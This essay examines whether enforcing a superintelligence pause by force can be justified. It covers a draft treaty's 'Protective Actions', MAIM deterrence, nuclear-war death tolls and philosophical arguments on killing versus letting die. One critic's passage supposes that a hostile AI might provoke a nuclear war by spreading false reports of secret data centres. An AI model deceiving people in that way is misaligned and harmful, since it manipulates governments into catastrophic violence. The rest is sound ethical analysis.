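The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts several steps before any use of force. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council (at first the United States and China) finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyberattacks to military action against AI hardware.

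Members may take such action against any country, including one that never joined or has left, if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians where practical, and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

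A country outside the treaty makes no such promise, and it is the most likely target. The draft also lets a member act without the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself, as with inspections.

The draft may require less evidence than it seems to, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a non-member that trained a protein-design model as large as ESM3, though the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

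Scher and colleagues say an explicit threat of force makes cheating less likely and lets the treaty set limits on how force is used. To reduce the need for force, they mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or build key data centres in third countries that could seize the centres. These measures would cause few deaths, but they could not stop a country that had kept its chips outside the system.

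### Deterrence without a treaty

States might also use force in an AI race without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could dominate them. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn it into a workable system of deterrence.

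In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney splits the prediction into three claims about a leading United States and a trailing China, and gives each a rough probability.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China attacks or sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

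Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its designers hope. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney's probabilities are personal judgments, but if they are right, the dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the intended one.

Critics doubt that the stand-off would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that each side would need to see what the other was building and be able to disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, does not mainly rely on retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until missiles are in the air, but under MAIM a state has to act on a guess about how close its rival is to superintelligence. If it guesses wrong, it attacks a harmless project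 or acts too late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

Two proposals from researchers at RAND, an American think tank, are meant to avoid such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both plans would probably reduce deaths in war, but Frelinger and Mueller's would not provide a pause, because they also want to avoid disrupting American progress.

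### How many a nuclear war would kill

The most cited estimate comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022), who modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the Earth and reduce harvests and fish catches.

| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
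| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, famine endangers about fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of those endangered live in countries that took no part in the fighting. Xia and colleagues did not model a war between the United States and China in detail. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so such a war might fall between the last two rows.

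The amount of soot is the largest uncertainty. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small nuclear weapons and found that too little soot rose high enough to change the climate much. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the simulation assumed a place with unusually little to burn. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large gaps in knowledge at every stage from explosion to famine.

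How people would respond is also uncertain. The figures in the table assume that countries stop trading food and that each feeds as many of its people as it can while the rest get nothing. Morgan Rivers and colleagues argued in 2024 that continued trade and a rapid change in what people grow and eat could prevent much of the famine. But a 2025 study of maize by Yuning Shi and colleagues found that the largest war would cut world production by about 80%, and that switching to better-suited varieties would raise the remaining harvest by only about a tenth.

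However, the famine figures leave out deaths from radiation, damage to the ozone layer and the collapse of hospitals. Five billion is therefore a reasonable figure for a very bad case, but a nuclear war could also kill around 500 million.

### The expected toll

If enforcing a pause brings a 1% chance of a war that kills five billion people, the expected toll is 50 million deaths, or about 0.6% of the 8.3 billion people alive. Counting only people now alive, the pause must reduce the probability of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to offset the risk of war. It must reduce it further to offset the deaths caused by delaying AI's benefits.

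The 1% combines a guess at the chance that members bomb a nuclear-armed country with a guess at the chance that the attack then leads to nuclear war. In the table, the first chance stays at 10% and the second varies.

| Chance that an attack leads to nuclear war | Overall chance of war | Expected deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 1% | 50 million | 0.6 points |
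| 50% | 5% | 250 million | 3 points |

Past conflicts cannot show which row is right. Nuclear-armed countries have fought each other directly at least four times: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025. None of these clashes went nuclear, but even if each had a 50% chance of doing so, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four did. The clashes also didn't involve destroying something that the other side thought would decide its future. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and historians still disagree about whether he was right.

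In the five-year example, the verified treaty cuts the risk by ten points, which is more than the expected war deaths in the bottom row (3 points) and the most pessimistic count of waiting deaths over five years (3.75 points) combined. A treaty that cut the risk by only one point could outweigh the expected war deaths in the first two rows but not in the third. For someone as sure of catastrophe as Yudkowsky, even the bottom row is small compared with the expected deaths from AI.

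This sum should include only the *added* danger of war, because a race could start a war too. If one in ten of the confrontations implied by Delaney's figures became a nuclear war, the race would carry a 1.7% chance of one. A treaty with a 1% chance would then make nuclear war less likely, but only if it ended the race. If two rivals signed a treaty and then fought over it, the treaty might add its own danger to the race's.

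On the impersonal view, the war counts for much less than 0.6 points because, unlike extinction, it would leave more than three billion survivors, whose descendants could rebuild. If a nuclear war had a 1% chance of permanently ending civilisation, a 1% chance of such a war would add only 0.01 points to the risk of lasting catastrophe.

### Would a treaty have to use force?

One critic of the TIME article asked readers to imagine the roles reversed, with China announcing that AI threatens everyone and giving the United States six months to shut down OpenAI or have Silicon Valley bombed. The critic put the chance that America would comply at under 1%, because giving in would invite more demands, and thought it more likely to hide its data centres and speed up its research. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and the danger from AI would not have fallen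 in either case.

The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending enormous sums on safety research or cutting off a defiant country's supply of chips. A hostile AI might start such a war by spreading false reports of secret data centres. The critic accepted that the proposal might make sense to someone who thought AI was nearly certain to kill everyone.

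Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was describing how to enforce a treaty, not an ultimatum by one country. If the United States, China and most others had agreed to stop, a smaller country that refused would face diplomacy and sanctions from all of them. It would probably give way long before anyone sent aircraft, and if everyone believed the threat of force, it might never have to be carried out.

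This is persuasive for countries that depend on imported chips and have no nuclear weapons. It is much less persuasive for Russia, or for the United States and China, which would have to enforce the treaty against each other. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, other countries imposed sanctions but did not attack, and it kept its weapons. Their restraint avoided a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. It also shows why a nuclear-armed government might doubt a threat to bomb its data centres. If treaty members carried out the threat anyway, they could start the war it was meant to prevent.

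### What past strikes achieved

Yudkowsky's precedent is Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which killed eleven people. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But in 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources and interviews, found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one in response. That programme took a slower technical route, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

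Other attacks on nuclear programs had different results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and Syria never rebuilt it, though a civil war began four years later. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly made, wrecked many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A leaked American assessment estimated that this delayed Iran's program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to its government, and about 30 in Israel.

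Most of these attacks seem to have delayed the target by no more than a few years, and at least one made the target more determined. An AI programme might recover more slowly, because few companies can make advanced chips and members would refuse to sell them. But it might recover faster, because a government can copy its models and methods to another site in hours.

If each attack on a country's AI program delays it only briefly, enforcing a long ban takes repeated attacks, and each one risks war. Suppose each attack on a determined nuclear-armed country delays its AI program by two years and has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war. Holding that country back for twenty years would take ten attacks, and the chance that at least one of them starts a nuclear war would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

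Attackers can also be wrong about what they are attacking. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Amy Hagopian and colleagues used a household survey to estimate about 405,000 excess deaths in Iraq by 2011, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000, even though neither side used nuclear weapons. An AI training run is harder to see from outside than a weapons factory, so a similar mistake is quite possible.

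### Deaths without a war

Sanctions can kill too, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health* by Francisco Rodríguez and colleagues linked sanctions imposed without UN approval to about 564,000 deaths a year worldwide, roughly as many as armed conflict causes. They found no clear effect from UN sanctions. The effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of the crises that provoke them. A ban on selling AI chips would do far less damage than cutting off a country's trade, but the draft treaty also allows general economic sanctions, and a government that believed its survival depended on AI might put up with them for years.

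Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would also hurt industry and financial markets. Most deaths from a recession would be in poor countries. Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady studied 59 developing countries and found that when income per person fell by 1%, between 0.24 and 0.40 more babies died for every 1,000 born. About 120 million babies are born in developing countries each year, so a 1% fall in income across all of them would mean roughly 30,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths. Nobody knows whether a pause would cause a fall that large.

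Repression is the hardest harm to count. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse the draft treaty's powers over hardware, training and researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, international control and openness as safeguards. They also argue that racing is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison depends on the ban staying narrow. It could not stay narrow once people could train dangerous models on home computers, which Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to monitor.

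## May people be killed to buy time?

Even if two policies delay AI by the same amount and result in the same number of deaths, one may be permissible and the other not. Suppose that each of the following policies delays superintelligence by five years, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and results in a million deaths.

- The late cure: governments agree on a ban and keep it. A million patients die of diseases that AI would have cured in time to save them.
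- The strike: a country outside the treaty starts to build superintelligence. When warnings and sanctions fail, the members lawfully bomb its data centres and power stations. They know that a million people who live nearby or depend on the electricity will die.
- The massacre: the members instead bomb the homes of a million civilians in that country. The deaths so terrify its leaders that they give up the project.

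Each policy saves 830 million lives in expectation (a tenth of 8.3 billion), so anyone who counts only lives must approve of all three equally. Most people would probably accept the late cure, hesitate over the strike and reject the massacre.

### Killing and letting die

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm. You are driving five people to hospital, and they will die if you arrive late. One person is blocking the road, and you will arrive in time only if you drive over them. Most people think you must stop. But if that person were instead drowning in a lake beside the road, and stopping to help would make you too late to save the five, most people think you could drive on. In both versions one person dies and five are saved, but you kill the person on the road and only let the drowning person die.

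Warren Quinn argued that a person's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so killing takes more to justify than letting die. If others could kill someone whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he argued, that person's body would in effect belong to the community. On this view, the strike and the massacre need a much stronger justification than the late cure, because the bombs kill civilians, while the delay lets patients die of disease.

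James Rachels tried to show in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems as bad as Smith. Quinn replies that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing, even though killing is harder to justify. Jones has no justification, whereas a government that bans superintelligence to prevent extinction has a serious one. Rachels's example therefore does little to show that the late cure and the strike are equally hard to defend.

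### Harm foreseen and harm intended

The strike and the massacre both kill, so something else has to separate them. The usual candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means. The standard example is a pair of wartime bombers. One attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. A well-known version of the doctrine, by Joseph Mangan, sets four conditions:

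- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good is important enough to justify the harm.

The massacre fails the third condition, because the deaths themselves make the government give in. The strike can meet the first three, so whether it is permissible depends on the fourth. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), added that attackers must accept some extra risk or give up some advantage to reduce the harm. The attackers here might have to warn the residents, even if that gave the owner time to move some chips, or spare a power station that supplies hospitals.

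One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the victims had all left the country the day before. The bombs would still destroy the data centres, but bombing empty homes would terrify nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a related principle, that nobody may use a person as a mere means without their consent. This principle explains why most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, but would not let a surgeon kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Turning the trolley would save the five workers even if the other track were empty, while the five patients need the healthy man's organs.

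The trolley case supports the strike less than it first seems to. Someone who turns a trolley redirects an existing danger, but treaty members who bomb a power station create a new danger for people who were threatened only by AI, as everyone was. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the bystander's version of the case famous, decided in 2008 that even turning the trolley was wrong.

Intentions are also hard to establish. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't need his victims to be dead, only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. By the same reasoning, the members could claim that they intended only to frighten a government and merely foresaw the deaths. Quinn avoided this problem by asking whether a plan deliberately involves people in something that harms them, in order to gain from their involvement. The massacre does this regardless of what its planners say they intended.

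| Policy | Do the governments kill? | Do they need the deaths? | Lives saved per life lost, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late cure | Probably not | No | 830 |
| Strike | Yes | No | 830 |
| Massacre | Yes | Yes | 830 |

### If only the outcome counts

Consequentialists judge acts only by their results. They count the deaths of the patient, the neighbour of the data centre and the bombed civilian equally, because each victim is just as dead and each family grieves as much. They can still oppose a massacre because of the wars and distrust it would cause, but they have no objection to it beyond its results.

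Defenders of killing to buy time can also argue from the badness of killing itself. Rawling writes in *Deontology* that if intentionally killing innocent people is bad, the consequentialist concludes that people should minimise such killings, even by committing one themselves. A company whose AI killed everyone would not have intended to, but it would still have killed far more people than a massacre carried out to delay AI. Defenders can therefore ask why a rule against killing should forbid the option with fewer deaths.

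Defenders of the rule against killing usually answer that it applies to each person's own conduct. It forbids me to kill, but doesn't require me to keep the world's total number of killings as low as possible. Critics find this self-absorbed, since it lets people keep their own conduct blameless while the world gets worse. Extinction makes this criticism more serious than usual, because nobody would be left to benefit from a person's refusal to kill.

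The philosopher John Harris gave the consequentialist argument another form in 1975. He imagined a lottery that picks healthy people at random and kills them so that each one's organs can save several others. Everyone's chance of a long life would rise, so everyone would seem to have a reason to agree. If the massacre's victims were drawn at random from the whole world, the odds would be even better, since each person would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of being killed and would gain ten percentage points of safety from AI. But nobody has agreed to such a lottery, and the massacre's victims all come from one country, chosen because others want to frighten its government.

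### Does a ban kill the patients?

The late cure is harder to classify than the table suggests, because a government that enforces a ban stops other people from helping, rather than only withholding its own help as it would by failing to fund medical research.

Philippa Foot distinguished starting a harmful sequence of events from removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and she counted the second as a way of allowing harm. On her account, a ban that kept a cure from a cancer patient would allow the patient to die, because the ban did not cause the cancer.

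Jeff McMahan thought that removing a barrier to harm is sometimes killing. In his best-known example, a person leaps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and the person's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy has surely killed the person, although he only removed a barrier. In McMahan's view, people who withdraw aid merely allow harm if they provided the aid and it either still needs their effort or has not yet begun to work. So a firefighter who moves his own net to save five others lets the first person die.

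A government would resemble that firefighter if it cancelled its own AI research, but not if it banned a company's, because the chips and models belong to somebody else. Taken literally, McMahan's test might count the ban as doing harm. But he devised the test for cases where someone takes away aid, and the ban would instead stop a company from developing aid that doesn't exist yet, since nobody has built the AI that would make the cures.

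Other philosophers put such cases in a separate category. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as morally like letting someone die, but worse if the person who interferes does not own what the victim needs. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. On either view, a ban needs more justification than a failure to fund research.

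A ban on superintelligence can be justified even if it prevents patients from being saved, because the rescue itself is dangerous. Suppose a firefighter wants to put out a burning building by blowing up a dam, with a 20% chance that the flood will drown the whole town. If a police officer stops him, the people in the building die, but the officer does not wrong them, because they had no right to be saved at that risk to everyone else. Developers who launched a superintelligence to save patients would be in the firefighter's position. If it killed everyone, they would have done that harm and not merely allowed it, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm counts for the ban as well as against it.

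This defence depends on the size of the risk and on what the ban covers. If the chance of a flood were one in a billion, the officer would have no good reason to interfere. An existing program that finds tumours on scans is nothing like a bomb under a dam. If officials used a broad legal definition of superintelligence to take a safe, working program away from hospitals, they would come much closer to pulling away the net.

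### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, makes the harshest version of the charge in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He declares that “any deceleration of AI will cost lives” and that deaths that AI could have prevented without the slowdown are “a form of murder”. He mentions deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

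Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI could end. The first question is less convincing now, since some later proposals are broad enough to slow medical AI too. The second is still a good reply, because slowing AI increases deaths overall only if AI would have saved more people than it killed, and supporters of a pause dispute that.

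Murder, in the ordinary sense, is an intentional and unjustified killing. Supporters of a pause do not intend any patient to die, and the pause would make AI just as safe if every patient recovered without AI's help. So even someone who counts a ban as killing should compare it to the strike rather than the massacre. The dam example shows that the ban may also be justified.

Calling a pause "murder" also treats having the cures as the normal state, so that a pause takes them away. People's judgments depend heavily on such starting points. In an experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose one programme over a gamble when told it would save 200 people, but 22% chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same result.

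Kamm thinks we should start from what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing. This supports Andreessen a little, because if legislators did nothing, companies would go on building AI and some patients might live. But if the developers did nothing, the same patients would die and nobody would face the danger from AI. Neither starting point is neutral between the patients and the people AI would endanger.

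Andreessen's claim is more defensible if he means only that deaths caused by waiting are real and that governments have to answer for them. A government would do something gravely wrong if it delayed AI for a trivial reason, such as protecting a favoured industry, and patients died as a result, but that would not make every delay murder.

### A right to technology that does not exist yet

Patients would have a stronger complaint if they had a right to the technology itself. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. One of their five arguments is based on human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advances and their benefits, and a later treaty calls for states to take steps to develop and spread science.

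The opening example is the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s. The family kept the instrument secret to protect its business, hiding it under the surgical drapes, and more than a century passed before another surgeon published a similar design. During that time, mothers and babies died, many of whom the forceps could have saved.

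The case for a right is strongest in a situation like that. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people can claim a technology as a human right when they need it to secure something basic, such as medicine during an epidemic. They think AI does not yet meet this condition for most uses, though it might later. Their other arguments apply more broadly, but all five concern how people should share the benefits of a technology, and none establishes a right to have it sooner.

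If there were a right to future cures, it would be hard to say who held it and who had to honor it. Everyone who could speed up research but chose other work might be violating it. A more modest and plausible claim is that nobody may obstruct a cure without good reason. A government that delays AI would then have to show that the danger is real and that its rules spare harmless medical research where they can. But a right to be cured would not include a right to put everyone else in danger, just as a patient's right to treatment does not include a right to a stranger's kidney.

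### Can the stakes justify killing?

Few people think it would be wrong to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save everyone else. Hegel warned against following the old maxim that justice must be done, though the world perish, to that extreme. His warning applies literally to a superintelligence that could kill everyone.

Threshold deontology tries to keep the rule against killing without this result. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Larry Alexander, 2000) describes the view as held by the legal philosopher Michael Moore. On this view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but once enough lives are at stake, doing so becomes permissible or even required. Many people may reason like this, since experiments suggest that their judgments about a killing depend on how many lives it would save and how likely it is to work.

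Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If killing one person is permissible to save 1,000, why not to save 999? Thresholds also create perverse incentives. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, a rescuer could endanger one more person and would then be permitted to kill someone to save them all. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) addresses Alexander's charge that thresholds are added ad hoc to save deontology from counterexamples and have nothing to do with its principles. It replies that whether the charge holds depends on the more basic question of how one understands deontology.

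Vagueness alone does not rule out a threshold, just as heaps exist even though no exact number of grains makes one. But the three policies show how much can depend on where the threshold is set. The massacre is expected to save 830 lives for each one it takes, so a required ratio of 100 to 1 would permit it and a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would forbid it. Neither ratio follows from any principle, and the stricter one would also forbid killing ten million people even if that were the only way to save the rest of humanity.

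A lesser-evil justification permits harming people who have a right not to be harmed when doing so prevents a far greater harm. In an example by Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. She acts permissibly, but the owner still has his rights, so she owes him compensation. People who are killed cannot be compensated. The rights of those harmed also help explain why the prevented harm must be *far* greater, not merely greater.

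How much greater the benefit must be may depend on whether the deaths are a side effect or intended. Suppose a death as a side effect requires saving at least 50 people, and an intended killing at least 1,000. At 830 lives saved per death, the strike meets its threshold and the massacre does not. But 830 is an average, and in nine cases out of ten the million deaths would make no difference, either because there would have been no catastrophe anyway (80%) or because one would happen despite the delay (10%). Killing for a one-in-ten chance of saving everyone is harder to defend than killing when the rescue is certain.

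### Supreme emergency

Walzer's version, which comes from war, allowed a country to attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, if the danger was imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind. His main example was the British bombing of German cities, which he thought might have been defensible early in the war, when Britain stood nearly alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike back. Most of the civilians died later, after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and that excuse no longer applied.

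Just war theorists disagree about whether a supreme emergency can justify killing civilians. Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some consider civilians' immunity absolute, while others think only an extreme case can override it. Critics say Walzer's supreme emergency doctrine contradicts his own attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, calls the doctrine morally troubling but defends it as consistent and tightly limited. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, thinks supreme emergencies need no special rules because they are just an important example of when people may justifiably violate rights.

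Extinction is terrible enough to meet Walzer's standard, but it is much less clear whether it is imminent, since experts disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. The British example also shows that the exception ends as soon as another method becomes available. A government that has not seriously tried inspections, chip controls or a treaty cannot claim to be in Britain's position in 1940.

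Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could also claim a supreme emergency. If China's leaders believed that an American superintelligence would end their country's independence, they could easily call that a supreme emergency to justify bombing American cities. People who accept the exception for themselves have to accept it for rivals with equally sincere fears, or explain why only their own fears justify it.

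### The deleted answer

In 2023 someone on Twitter asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He answered that the survivors would need a lasting food supply and enough people in contact with one another to keep the species going, with some to spare. He said humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the answer because he worried that some people would take it as a call for a nuclear first strike.

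It was not a call for one, and his additions to the TIME article had rejected nuclear strikes. But one critic thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. His defenders replied that a nuclear war that killed most people would be terrible, but still better than an uncontrolled AI that destroyed all life on Earth.

That defence is correct about which outcome is better. Nearly everyone would rather some people survived than none. It does not follow that anyone may kill to bring about the better outcome. It is better for five patients to live and one to die than the reverse, yet the surgeon still may not kill the healthy patient to save the other five. In his answer, Yudkowsky states how bad an outcome could be and still be better than extinction. But the question was how many people are *allowed* to die, so readers could easily take his answer as a statement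 of what governments may do.

The answer also leaves out probability. If a nuclear war were certain to kill five billion people, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 60 percentage points, by preventing AGI, to save as many people now alive in expectation as it killed. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI would cause extinction can believe the war would lower the probability that much. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, the war would kill at least three times as many people as it could save in expectation, though the comparison changes if future generations count.

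### The conditions for using force

Under theories of self-defence and just war, an attack must normally meet several conditions together. An air strike on a rogue data centre does better on some of these than on others, while the massacre does badly on nearly all of them. There is also the question of who may order the attack.

Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would work. Aquinas held that a man who defends himself with more violence than he needs acts unlawfully. Treaty members do not have to try hopeless alternatives, but they must choose sabotage over bombing if sabotage would work, and a chip embargo over either if an embargo would work. Raising the estimate of AI risk from 20% to 90% does not help satisfy this condition, because it makes stopping the project more important without making killing the only way to stop it. The massacre fails this condition in almost any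 realistic case, since anyone able to destroy a million homes could destroy the data centres instead.

In assessing proportionality, McMahan distinguishes harm to people responsible for a threat from harm to bystanders, which is much harder to justify. Suppose a bystander's death counts for as much as 100 lives saved. The strike would then have to save 100 million people in expectation, so it must cut extinction risk by about 1.2 percentage points. A ten-point cut would easily meet that threshold, but a one-point cut would not.

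The danger of a wider war can reverse this result. If the target has nuclear weapons and the strike carries a 2% chance of a war that kills five billion people, it adds 100 million expected deaths. The treaty members might argue that the other side would cause most of those deaths, so they should count for less than deaths from the members' own bombs. But the strike is unjustified if each one counts for more than about seven lives saved.

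An attack must also have a reasonable chance of success. The three policies are assumed to delay AI, but past strikes on nuclear programmes often gained less than five years. If the strike had a one-in-four chance of producing the full delay and otherwise achieved nothing, it would save an expected 208 million lives or so, rather than 830 million. The massacre is less likely to work. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941 without making Britain surrender. *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape's study of air campaigns, found that governments rarely give in because an enemy kills their civilians.

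Supporters of early force have their best case against the requirement that a threat be imminent. Traditionally, a country may strike first only when an attack is about to happen, partly because waiting gives it time to find other solutions and to learn whether it was mistaken. With superintelligence, the last chance to act might come months before any visible harm. David Luban argued in 2004 that the probability of a threat matters, not only how soon it will come. But he feared that a general permission for preventive war would let rivals treat each other as legitimate targets and make wars far more common. He therefore limited the permission to threats from rogue states with a violent ideology, a record of violence and growing means to carry it out. A country that builds AI to become rich would not necessarily fit that description.

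Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, also writing in 2004, were more open to preventive force than Luban. They argued that it can be justified when someone wrongly imposes a terrible risk on others, even if no attack is imminent, but only within institutions that hold those who use force to account for their evidence and their mistakes. Their account fits a reckless AI project better than Luban's does, because the developers could endanger everyone without meaning to. The evidence would be harder to provide, since inspectors may be able to show that a country is training a large model, but nobody can yet show that a particular model would escape control.

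The last condition is liability. In McMahan's theory, people lose their right not to be harmed if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat and harming them is necessary to avert it. Responsibility does not require malice. McMahan argued that even a careful driver whose car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian is liable to defensive force, because she chose to do something she knew could endanger others. By that standard, researchers who knowingly build a system that may kill everyone could be liable to some harm, such as losing their chips or going to prison. They are not liable to be killed, because arresting them would stop them just as well, and if colleagues could replace them, killing them would not avert the threat.

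Nearly all the victims of the strike and the massacre have no such responsibility. The commentary on the 2025 draft treaty estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. Even if all of them were killed and all were liable, they would be only half a percent of the million dead. The rest would include cleaners, shopkeepers and children. In 2006 McMahan raised a similar objection to preventive war in general, that it kills soldiers who have not yet done anything to lose their right to life. The objection is even stronger when the victims are civilians.

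### When catastrophe seems nearly certain

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 90% and five years of delay would halve it. Each of the three policies then saves about 3.7 billion lives in expectation, or 3,700 for each death it leads to. Many threshold deontologists would consider that enough to permit an intended killing, at least if no other method existed.

A high estimate also supports the argument that the victims lose much less if everyone is going to die anyway. The usual comparison is a lifeboat whose passengers will all starve unless they kill and eat one of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, views that focus on what the agent does can permit this, because the killer only hastens a death that was coming. Views that forbid using people still condemn it. In 1884, English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy in such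 a boat.

Even if the killing in the lifeboat was permissible, it is a poor comparison for the massacre. At a 90% risk, each victim still had a 10% chance of living, which would have risen to 55% if governments had gained the same five years in another way. The sailors had no other food, but a government with bombers could attack the machines instead. Extreme stakes might permit that strike if the alternatives had failed, the evidence was good and the danger of a wider war was small. But killing civilians is not necessary, however high the stakes, if something less terrible would produce the same delay.

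The person who feels certain may also be wrong, and people with opposite beliefs can feel equally certain. Someone who took Andreessen's claim literally could conclude that legislators who vote for a pause are murdering patients, and that force against them is defence of the innocent. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone could conclude the same about its developers. Both could sincerely estimate that many lives are at stake, so such an estimate cannot by itself make killing permissible.

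## Who is entitled to decide?

A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk of death, and a government that delays it makes patients wait longer for cures. Hardly any of the people affected have agreed to either. They can't opt out, because extinction would kill everyone and patients can't take drugs that haven't been developed.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

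Häggström compares Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, with the driver. He notes that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, that far more is at stake, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers. He thinks all three differences give Altman even more reason to hold back.

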